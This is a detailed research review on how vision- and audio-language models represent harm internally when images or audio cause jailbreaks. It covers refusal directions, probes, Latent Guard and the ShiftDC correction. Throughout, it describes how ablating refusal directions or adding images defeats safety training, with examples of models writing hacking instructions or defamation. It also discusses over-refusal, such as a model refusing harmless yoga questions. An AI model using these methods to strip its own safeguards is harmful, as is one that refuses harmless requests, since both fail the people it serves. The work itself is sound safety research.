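# Whether models still recognise harm internally when they fail to refuse multimodal inputs

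## What does it mean to say that a model recognises harm?

Vision-language models take images as well as text, and audio-language models take speech or other sound as well as text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. This training often works less well when the input includes an image or a recording. A model that refuses a written request may answer the same request when an image accompanies it. An input that gets past refusal is called a jailbreak. Some researchers now look for the cause of these failures in the numbers a model computes as it processes its input.

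*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open vision-language model, on 1,110 malicious written requests. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests when they came without pictures. When each request, worded identically, came with a harmless picture that the model did not need in order to answer, the rate rose to 61.5%. With a blank image instead, it was 56.9%.

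LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, but newer ones have a milder form of the same weakness. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two versions of harmful requests, one wholly in text and one with part of the meaning in an image. GPT-5.4-mini refused 83% of the text versions and 57% of the versions with an image, while Gemini-3-Flash refused 69% and 47%. Images do not always weaken refusal, though. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that a blank image made some models refuse less and others refuse more.

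Two explanations fit the LLaVA case. One is detection failure, where the model's hidden states (the vectors of numbers it holds for each piece of the input) no longer register the harm when the image is present, so nothing triggers a refusal. The other is that the model recognises the harm, in the sense that its hidden states still register it, but answers anyway.

Understanding what a request is about is different from registering it as harmful, and a model's answer rarely shows whether it did both. A relevant answer is evidence only of understanding. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a user who asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet "with both hands", next to a picture suggesting that the friend may not be able to use both. The model wrote an ordinary invitation, apparently having missed the cue. In another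 example, the model chatted about eating 1,000 burgers in 24 hours. It had plainly understood the subject but did not connect it with any danger to health.

The MMAligner study checked the answers that Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, gave when it failed to refuse harmful requests with images. It found that 97.7% of them engaged at least partly with the harmful intent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety mechanism had failed and perception had not. The figure shows that the model understood what the user wanted, but not whether anything in the model marked the request as harmful.

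The difference matters for both repair and monitoring. The MMAligner study frames repair as a choice between reactivating a safety mechanism and rebuilding one. If refusal still works but harmful images don't trigger it, developers may be able to reconnect the two with little new data. If the model has no usable signal of harm for such inputs, they have to train one into it. An activation monitor, which flags harmful use by reading a model's hidden states instead of its text, could catch a request that the model registers as harmful but still answers. It would miss requests whose harm leaves no trace in those states.

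### From the picture to the first word of the answer

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) describes a vision-language model as a chain of three parts: a vision encoder, a projector, and a language backbone, which is the text model that reads the projector's output and writes the answer.

The encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors. In Google's Gemma 3, for example, the encoder cuts a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches then reduces the number of vectors to 256. These figures come from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The projector then converts each vector to the length the language backbone uses. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the projector is a small two-layer network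 that also merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

The vectors that come out are visual tokens. A token is a language model's unit of input. A text token is a word or part of one, and the model looks up its vector in a table. Visual tokens have no entry in the table, but they are part of the same sequence as the text tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the backbone of Qwen2.5-VL receives them just as it receives the vector of any other token.

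Audio-language models are built the same way, with an audio encoder at the front. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, describe them as a speech front end attached to a text model that has already had safety training. Designs vary, however. For example, DeSTA2.5, one of the five models they examine closely, keeps the text model's weights frozen and gives that model a written transcript along with the audio vectors.

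The backbone works through the sequence in layers. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$. The layer makes two additions to it:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Attn stands for attention, which brings in information from other tokens. MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers (*Ovis-Embedding*, 2026), so even a short request produces many vectors to examine.

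The subscript $1{:}i$ means that a token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so its hidden state depends only on them. If an image follows a written request, it cannot alter the request's hidden states, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their work on blank images. It can affect only the hidden states at later positions.

Those later positions include a few fixed tokens from the chat template, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. At the last input token, the model turns the top layer's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses these scores to pick the first token of the answer. Information about the request can influence that choice only if it reaches the last position, which is why so many studies read hidden states there.

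For refusal the first word is often telling. In the answers that Foo and Lee saved from the audio-language model Qwen2.5-Omni, all 300 refusals opened with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". They therefore measure a model's lean towards refusal with a margin:

$$G = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t}$$

Here $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, $R$ is a list of words that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and $C$ is a list of words that typically open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". A higher $G$ means a stronger lean towards refusing.

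Refusal training has dealt mostly with text. Harmful examples that combine text and images are much harder to collect, and D'Incà and colleagues note that multimodal models typically inherit their safety from the language backbone, with little safety training of their own. Liu and colleagues add that developers usually train the vision and language parts separately. They suspect that inputs with images therefore land in a region of hidden-state space where the backbone's safety was never optimised. Some newer models, such as Qwen3.5, are instead trained on interleaved text, images and video. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four such natively multimodal models and six built by attaching an encoder to a finished text model. In both kinds, refusal relied mainly on a small set of neurons that respond to harmful text. Training on text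 and images together may thus matter less than it seems, at least for where refusal comes from.

### Directions, probes and interventions

The refusal direction, which most of this research uses in some form, comes from work on text models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states at the template tokens after the instruction. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

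$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This is a difference-of-means direction. Each layer and template position gives one candidate, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on additional instructions while disturbing the model least.

To find out whether the direction mattered, they intervened on the hidden states in two ways. Ablation removes whatever part of a hidden state lies along the direction. With $\hat{r}$ for the direction scaled to length one,

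$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Steering adds the direction instead, with a number $\alpha$ setting the strength:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

Ablating the direction at every layer and token largely disabled refusal. For example, Llama 3 8B had declined to write a defamatory article claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin, but wrote one after the ablation. Steering with the direction at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

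When Arditi and colleagues built the ablation permanently into Llama 2 7B, it was much less effective under the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The model complied with only 22.6% of harmful test requests under that prompt, compared with 79.9% when it had no system prompt. Later work has also complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, that control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

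A more basic problem is that what the direction represents is ambiguous. The harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused, so the difference of means mixes harm with refusal. Other researchers have since found a separate harmfulness direction in text models, which they read at the end of the request itself.

Once a direction is fixed, a researcher can score any input by projecting its hidden state onto it:

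$$s(x) = \hat{r} \cdot x$$

The score is a single number. A threshold splits inputs into a harmful side and a harmless side, and can be set, for example, midway between the average scores for harmful and harmless text.

A linear probe also produces a score from a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers, but training on labelled examples chooses the weights:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

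What a probe detects depends on how its training inputs are labelled. A probe trained only on images labelled "harmful" or "safe" may learn to detect weapons rather than harm. Li and colleagues guard against this by using the model's behaviour as well, training their probe to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from safe requests that it answered. Their probe is meant to detect an active refusal mechanism rather than harm itself, so its results are not interchangeable with those of a probe trained on content labels. In both cases, a successful probe shows only that the model's internal activations correlate with the labels.

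Researchers often evaluate such scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it stays the same if every score rises or falls by the same amount, while accuracy at a fixed threshold can drop sharply.

Interventions need a control, since any large change to a hidden state might disturb the output. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) includes one. It used 63 requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B always refused as text. With jailbreak images attached, the model refused 16% of them. The image-induced shift is the change in the hidden state when an image is added to the same text. Subtracting the average direction of this shift at one layer raised refusal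 to 62%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left refusal at 16%, so the effect depended on the direction of the change and not only on its size.

Yin and colleagues calculated those percentages by matching the model's output against a list of refusal phrases. When they had another language model judge the answers instead, the refusal rate with images and no intervention was 81 to 95% across the models and layers they tested, compared with 11 to 32% by phrase matching. The judge counted soft refusals and deflections that the list missed. Removing the shift still helped in most cases, but the average benefit fell from 41 percentage points to 8. Some apparent cases of harm recognised but not refused may therefore be refusals that phrase matching failed to detect.

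### Four senses of recognition

With these tools, "the model recognises the harm" can mean four things, each with its own test:

- The harm is *readable*: a probe can tell harmful inputs from harmless ones by their hidden states.
- The input lies *on the harmful side*: its hidden state falls past the threshold on a direction that researchers learned from text.
- The harm signal is *used*: removing or adding it changes the output, and a random change of the same size does not.
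- The harm is *stated*: the model says in words that the request is harmful, whether in its answer, in its written reasoning or in reply to a direct question.

The sense that matters depends on the purpose. An activation monitor needs only to be able to read harm from the model's activations, since it can raise an alarm whatever the model does next. If the monitor reuses a threshold set on text inputs, harmful inputs with images must also fall on the harmful side of that threshold. A developer who hopes to restore refusal by correcting hidden states needs a signal that the model uses.

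Harm can still be readable along a direction when harmful requests no longer fall on the harmful side of the threshold. Suppose harmful text requests score 5 on some direction and harmless ones score 1, with the threshold at 3. Attaching an image lowers every score by 3, so harmful requests now score 2 and harmless ones −2. The AUROC is still 1, so harm is as readable as before, but the text threshold now classifies every harmful request as harmless.

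Similar shifts occur in real models. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on text and found that the probes labelled about 70% of unsafe inputs with images as safe. D'Incà and colleagues found the opposite error in Gemma 3, where hidden states for both safe and unsafe images pointed towards refusal. When they subtracted the average hidden state for meaningless, randomly coloured images, the safe and unsafe images moved to the correct sides. A hidden state may therefore fall on the harmful side merely because the input includes an image.

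A probe may also detect harm at a layer where the model makes little use of that information to refuse. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee could separate harmful from harmless spoken requests at layer 8 with an AUROC of at least 0.997, but ablating the direction at that layer lowered the refusal margin by only 0.10. Ablating it at layer 16 lowered the margin by 7.10, more than its original average of 6.85. The near-perfect AUROC may partly reflect phrasing, since only the harmless requests followed templates, which probably made the two sets easier to tell apart.

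A model can use a signal to different degrees. The signal can affect how strongly the model leans towards refusal without determining what the model writes. In DeSTA2.5, ablation lowered the margin by 6.03, nearly as much as in Qwen2.5-Omni, but turned none of the refusals into harmful answers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it turned three quarters of the refusals into harmful answers.

Refusal also need not accompany the other signs of recognition. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further training on harmless data can weaken refusal while harmfulness can still be read from the model's internal states. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a closely parallel result for stated harm in text models. Ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3, an open model from the research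 institute Ai2, cut its refusal rate from 25% to zero but barely changed its performance at judging right and wrong (0.73 against 0.75).

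## Do text-only models represent harm separately from the decision to refuse?

Text-only models largely represent harm separately from the decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a harmfulness direction in text models that differs from the refusal direction. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) confirmed the distinction in 15 models, but found it much easier to make the harm signal inaccurate than the earlier paper had reported.

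An illustrative example shows what goes wrong when a single direction mixes harm with refusal, as the refusal direction does. Suppose a hidden state held only two numbers, one for how harmful the request seems and one for how strongly the model leans towards refusing. A benign request sits at (0, 0) and a refused harmful request at (3, 3). The direction from one to the other, scaled to length one, gives every request the score

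$$s = \frac{\text{harm} + \text{refusal}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| Invented request | Harm | Refusal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, answered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, refused | 3 | 3 | 4.24 |
| Harmful, recognised but not refused | 3 | 0 | 2.12 |
| Harmful, only half detected | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| Harmless, refused by mistake | 0 | 3 | 2.12 |

On a single scale that combines harm recognition and refusal, a request that the model recognises as harmful but doesn't refuse falls exactly halfway. A request whose harm the model only half registers falls at the same point, as does a harmless request that it refuses by mistake. A researcher who sees a jailbreak with a score of 2.12 therefore can't tell whether the model missed some of the harm or registered all of it and answered anyway. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring harm recognition and refusal separately.

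### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues looked for representations of harm and refusal at different places in the prompt. In chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, they read hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. Only fixed template tokens lie between the two, and both come late enough to carry information about the entire request. The researchers chose these positions because the models refused far fewer harmful instructions without the template tokens. This suggested to them that refusal sometimes forms while the model processes the template, after it has read the request.

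Models refuse most harmful instructions and answer most harmless ones, so the exceptions are the informative cases. The researchers sorted instructions without jailbreak wording into four groups, by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. At each layer, they checked whether the exceptions lay closer to the cluster of refused harmful instructions or to the cluster of accepted harmless ones.

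Zhao and colleagues found that the models' internal representations grouped by harm at the end of the instruction. Harmful instructions that the model accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless instructions that it refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, the representations grouped by whether the model refused, so accepted harmful instructions resembled other accepted instructions and refused harmless ones resembled other refused instructions. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, and the last token of the instruction was the only one where both accepted harmful and refused harmless instructions grouped by harm in all the models.

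Clustering alone doesn't settle whether models represent harm separately from the decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues note that representations at the end of the prompt may also track harm, and that the exceptions there may be requests whose harmfulness the model misjudged.

The evidence from the end of the instruction also has a problem. To label instructions as accepted or refused at that position, Zhao and colleagues ran the models without the template. Mishra and colleagues did the same with 18 models and found that it mostly made the replies incoherent. Refusals fell, but compliance did not rise. In Llama 3 8B, the group of "accepted" harmful instructions grew from 39 to 226, but the model had not complied with most of the added instructions. The resemblance between "accepted" harmful instructions and refused ones is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

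### Steering the model's judgment

Interventions give better evidence. Zhao and colleagues computed both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction as differences of means, taking the first at the end of the instruction and the second at the end of the prompt. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

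Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless instructions made the models refuse them, so ordinary steering can't show that the directions do different things. The researchers therefore designed a "reply inversion task". After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model then has to respond to a harmful request with a word that normally signals agreement, and to a harmless one with a word that normally signals refusal.

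When the user wants to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction doesn't change it. When the user wants to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes that answer to "No".

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges a request, whereas the refusal direction mainly triggers words of refusal. The test supports the claim about harmfulness well, since a direction that merely encouraged refusal would not produce "Certainly". It is less informative about the refusal direction, because if that direction just makes "No" more likely, the model will say "No" about the cake whether or not its judgment has changed.

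A reader on the forum LessWrong made a related objection that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, because refusing means declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes the effect of steering with it, and that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. They expected that without the two prescribed answers, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes still answer something like "No".

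### Jailbreaks, mistaken refusals and fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues scored each jailbreak prompt for harm and for refusal, according to which cluster it lay closer to at each position. Jailbreaks generally moved the refusal score to the accepting side, but for some of them the harm score stayed high. In those cases the model did not refuse but still recognised the harm, at least in the sense that its hidden state fell on the harmful side. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that kinds of jailbreak differ in which of the two signals they suppress.

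In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still ended in a harmful answer. This share probably varies a good deal between models, since even the jailbreaks that work differ from one model to another. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues gave 75 small models the same safety training, each with two random seeds. Two copies of the same pretrained model were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. For models pretrained separately on the same data, the correlation was 0.811.

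Conversely, Zhao and colleagues found that harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses tend to register as harmless at the end of the instruction. Mishra and colleagues tested a request for synonyms of "happy" that the writer can "murder" in the opening of an essay. Gemma 3 12B fit the pattern, refusing the request although its score at the end of the instruction was too low to raise an alarm. Llama 3 8B did not fit it, because it answered the request even though the one violent word made its score there high enough to raise an alarm.

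*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) suggests that mistaken refusals may also arise differently from justified ones. Ablating a refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But the harmless requests that the model wrongly refused overlapped along that direction with the harmless requests it answered, so the direction did little to distinguish them.

Zhao and colleagues also examined models deliberately fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. The fine-tuning changed the models' behaviour but left the harm signal at the end of the instruction largely unchanged. This agrees with the finding that harmfulness remains readable after fine-tuning on harmless data has weakened refusal.

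### A test that uses disagreements between models

Harm and refusal go together so often that a score can predict both without showing which one it tracks. Mishra and colleagues got around this by comparing models that disagree. For two models $A$ and $B$, they took the prompts that exactly one of them refuses. On those prompts, $\pi_{AB}$ is the AUROC with which $A$'s internal score picks out $A$'s own refusals, and $\pi_{BA}$ is the same for $B$. They then computed

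$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If both scores reflect only what the request looks like, they rank the prompts identically. An AUROC of 0.7 for $A$'s refusals then implies an AUROC of 0.3 for $B$'s, so $\Pi$ is zero. If each score follows its own model's decision, $\Pi$ is positive.

With the scoring method of Zhao and colleagues, the median $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt, while the probability that a model's first word opens a refusal gave 0.45. These results are the best evidence for the separation, because they cover models from four developers and don't depend on running them without a template.

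The separation is incomplete. Six of the 15 models, mostly those that refuse often, still showed traces of their own mistaken refusals at the end of the instruction. The separation also varies by layer. At the end of the prompt, scores from the first 30% of layers contained almost no information about the individual model's decision, while those from the last 30% contained a good deal. Chua and colleagues, who found separate directions in five model families, saw a related pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers.

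Models can represent harm separately from refusal and still use it when deciding whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of hidden states between matched requests in OLMo-3 to test which parts would transfer refusal. Copying a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as copying a wider set of moral directions, whereas the model's judgments of right and wrong changed more as more directions were copied. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend partly on a harm signal. However, the experiment used only 42 pairs of requests, and in Llama 3.1 refusal responded to broader moral content.

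Harm and refusal may be separable partly because models learn them at different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3's moral directions had formed by the end of pretraining, when the model had only learned to predict text. At that stage, the closest precursor to the eventual refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with it. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that harmfulness directions from late pretraining steer the finished chat model modestly, while those from any later stage steer it much more effectively.

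Some work finds several refusal directions, which complicates the picture of one axis for harm and one for refusal but does not overturn it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the directions for 11 kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and some pairs were close to right angles. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the kinds share, plus others that shape the style of each refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* also finds cones of refusal directions. A low score on one refusal direction is therefore weak evidence that a model has no inclination to refuse.

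Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. A harmfulness direction learned from one category may therefore fail to detect harm in another.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, on the harm signal at the end of the instruction. It compares a new request with the average harmful and the average harmless example at every layer. With $h_\ell$ for the request's hidden state at layer $\ell$, and $\mu_\ell^{+}$ and $\mu_\ell^{-}$ for the harmful and harmless averages, its score is

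$$\frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \left[ \cos(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{+}) - \cos(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{-}) \right]$$

The detector flags a request if the score is zero or higher. It needs only about 100 examples of each class and reuses hidden states that the model already computes.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. On prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2 by persuasion, such as a harmful request that gives a respectable reason, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly and Llama Guard 3 classified 17.8% correctly. Across types of jailbreak, they judged Latent Guard comparable to Llama Guard 3 or better.

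Mishra and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested both detectors on 2,248 requests with misleading wording. Harmful requests were rephrased or wrapped in justifications, while harmless ones contained alarming words or jailbreak-style wrapping. Latent Guard's median AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.81 for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 did better in every model and also on the persuasion prompts.

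The difference in scoring probably explains much of the conflict. Every prompt in the persuasion test of Zhao and colleagues was harmful, so accuracy is just the share of prompts flagged, and a detector can raise it by flagging more of everything. Mishra and colleagues instead let each detector flag only as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Under that rule, Latent Guard flagged 23% of the harmful prompts, while the models themselves refused 32% and Llama Guard 3 flagged about 40%.

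Latent Guard also did worse than a classifier based only on which words and word pairs a prompt contains, which is a bigger problem for the idea of an internal harm judgment. That classifier reached an AUROC of 0.75 with 20 times as many training examples, but giving Latent Guard the same number raised its AUROC only to 0.65. Much of what Latent Guard detects at the end of the instruction could therefore be the wording of the request.

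Some of the models' representation of harm goes beyond wording, though. A linear probe at the same position, trained on 2,000 examples of each class, largely held up on persuasive prompts. Its AUROC on them was 0.11 higher than that of a classifier trained on general-purpose text embeddings of the same examples, and it was higher in all 15 models. The hidden states thus held information about disguised harm that Latent Guard's simple averages did not extract. On the full set of reworded requests, the probe's advantage was only 0.02 (0.81 against 0.79).

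## Do images hide the harm from the model, or only stop it from refusing?

Two research groups studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and reached opposite conclusions. Zou and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that images hide the harm from the model, because the hidden states of a harmful request look safe when an image is present. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, concluded that the model still recognises the harm and only fails to refuse. Both groups read hidden states at the last input token, so the reading position doesn't explain the disagreement.

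The two studies differed more in their inputs. Zou and colleagues mostly used implicit harm, where the text is harmless and the harm comes from the image, while Wei and colleagues mostly used explicit harm, where the text itself states the harm.

### How images move the hidden states

The dispute grew out of two earlier studies. In one, Liu and colleagues investigated why models answer so many more malicious requests that include a picture. They gave three models the same requests in five forms: with the original picture, a blank image, a noisy version of the picture, a written caption instead of the picture, or the text alone. They then used principal component analysis to plot the top layer's hidden states along the two directions in which these varied most. Requests with an image fell in a different region from those without one.

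Those plots include only malicious requests, so they show that images move the hidden states, but not that harmful and harmless requests become harder to tell apart.

Liu and colleagues also tried to undo the move, with a correction they named CMRM. It estimates the effect of having an image at all by comparing the text alone with the same text plus a meaningless image, and adds the difference back:

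$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h_{\text{image}} + \big(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{meaningless}}\big)$$

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this cut the rate of unsafe answers to 3.2%, close to the rate for text alone. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 68.0% to 66.1%. If the user's picture is itself the meaningless image, two terms cancel and the formula returns the text-only state, in which refusal works. That would help whether the image had hidden the harm or only blocked the refusal, so the result fits both explanations.

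In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) compared harmful with harmless instructions using VLGuard, a dataset that pairs each safe image with one instruction of each kind. The two kinds formed clearly separate clusters in the language backbones of three LLaVA models. In the finished vision-language models, they stayed mostly separate when the input was text only, but mixed once the images were added. Guo and colleagues concluded that the image input undermines safety, and that the models had not simply forgotten their safety training while learning to handle images.

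Their method may have caused some of the mixing. For inputs with images, they averaged the hidden states over all text and image tokens. Zhang and colleagues count about 580 tokens per image in LLaVA-1.5, so a 30-token instruction would contribute only about 5% of the average. If the image comes first, the hidden states of its tokens can't depend on the instruction. The average might therefore have hidden a clear difference in the text tokens.

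### The evidence for detection failure

Zou and colleagues took their harmful inputs from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that pairs an innocent question, such as "How to make this product?", with a picture of something like a bomb. They made a text version of each input by replacing the picture with a caption the model itself had written, so the two versions had roughly the same content. The harmless inputs came from LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of questions about pictures used to train LLaVA.

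The researchers trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless inputs in two early open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. On the text versions, the probes were right about 90% of the time in the middle layers. Probes trained and tested on the versions with pictures were right only about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

A uniform shift can't explain the 65%, because it would leave harm as readable as before. The test used only 32 instructions of each kind, in three picture formats. But even if the three formats count as one, the margin of error for 64 instructions is about 12 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

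The text-trained probes labelled about 70% of unsafe inputs with pictures as safe, but they labelled about 95% of safe inputs correctly. The researchers call this "safety perception distortion", meaning that the picture makes the model overestimate how safe a request is.

To measure the distortion, they computed two differences of means at each layer:

$$s = \mu_{\text{text, safe}} - \mu_{\text{text, unsafe}}, \qquad m = \mu_{\text{image, unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{text, unsafe}}$$

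The vector $s$, which the researchers call the safety-relevant shift, points from unsafe text to safe text. The vector $m$ is the average change when a picture replaces its caption. The cosine similarity between them measures how directly the picture moves a harmful input towards the safe side.

The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for harmful inputs that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank images also moved harmful requests towards the safe side. Zou and colleagues report a clear positive correlation between this similarity and attack success rate. But the correlation is based on only four groups of inputs per model, and two of them have success rates of 100% and 0% because the researchers sorted them by outcome. The large difference in cosine similarity between these two groups is more informative.

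Their correction, ShiftDC, removes the part of the change that lies along $s$ and keeps the rest, so that the model still has the visual information. For a single input with a picture, and the same input with a caption instead,

$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{image}} - \frac{(x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{caption}}) \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $s$ gives $\hat{x} \cdot s = x_{\text{caption}} \cdot s$, so the corrected state has the same safety score as the captioned version. ShiftDC copies this score from the caption rather than recovering a faint harm signal from the image's own hidden state.

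ShiftDC cut the attack success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench from 70.5% to 43.6% when the pictures combined a generated scene with written keywords. The rate stayed high mainly because five of the benchmark's 13 categories cover requests such as legal opinions and financial advice, which the model nearly always gives, with or without a picture. For illegal activity, the rate fell from 78.3% to 7.2%. Scores on two tests of visual ability hardly changed. The average answer took 0.60 seconds instead of 0.34 because the model first has to write a caption.

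Zou and colleagues also asked the models whether each request was harmful, yes or no. ShiftDC raised their accuracy on inputs with pictures to about the level for text. This is better evidence for detection failure than the drop in attacks. In the reply inversion task of Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction pushed a text model towards "No" even when "No" was the wrong answer. If ShiftDC only restored refusal words, it should therefore have made the models answer "No" when asked whether harmful requests were harmful. Their accuracy rose instead, which suggests that ShiftDC changed how they judged harm.

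### The evidence that models recognise harm and still answer

Wei and colleagues argue that inputs with implicit harm are unsuitable for answering this question. To move the harm into the picture, researchers have to rewrite the text, for example from "hack into personal devices" to "perform this activity". If the model then answers, the cause may be the new wording rather than the picture. Some harms, such as fraud or invasion of privacy, are also much harder to infer from a picture alone than a bomb is, so a model that misses them may have had too little information.

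They therefore left the harmful text unchanged and added images. The requests came from HADES, a set of 750 harmful requests in five categories, and from the explicit version of MM-SafetyBench. They paired each request with a computer-generated scene, an image of harmful keywords, or both, which made 7,290 inputs. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

Wei and colleagues found that harmless inputs, refused harmful inputs and jailbroken inputs form three separate groups in the hidden states. In a plot of LLaVA's layer 19, the first principal component separated harmless inputs from all harmful ones, and the second separated refused inputs from jailbroken ones. Linear probes trained to sort inputs into these three classes were almost perfect in the middle and deep layers, and the other two models gave similar results. If the models had answered harmful requests because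 they mistook them for harmless ones, the hidden states for jailbroken inputs should have resembled those for harmless requests that the models answered.

The jailbroken answers provided another kind of evidence, because many contained safety warnings, including some answers to requests with implicit harm. In one example, LLaVA wrote step-by-step instructions for breaking into someone's device and ended with a reminder that hacking is illegal. It had plainly connected the request with wrongdoing, at least by the end of the answer. But the warning may partly be a response to what the model had just written rather than to anything it detected beforehand.

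It is hard to say how common real warnings were, because Wei and colleagues counted any answer that included a phrase from a list. Some entries, such as "illegal" and "unethical", are reasonable signs of recognition, but others, such as "please note that" and "it is essential to", are stock phrases. In the hacking example, this method would count "it is essential to" as a safety warning, although the phrase introduces advice on covering one's tracks.

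*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of vision-language models, uses a stricter measure. One call to a judge model checks whether the answer shows awareness of the specific hazard. The answer has to name, describe or allude to the hazard, so a stock phrase is not enough. A separate call checks whether the answer withholds the help requested. An answer that shows awareness and helps anyway counts as "informed compliance".

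### The jailbreak direction

Wei and colleagues next looked for the part of the image-induced shift that turns a refusal into an answer. They took the average hidden state of harmful inputs that the model had answered and subtracted the average for those it had refused. Scaled to length one, this gives the jailbreak direction at each layer:

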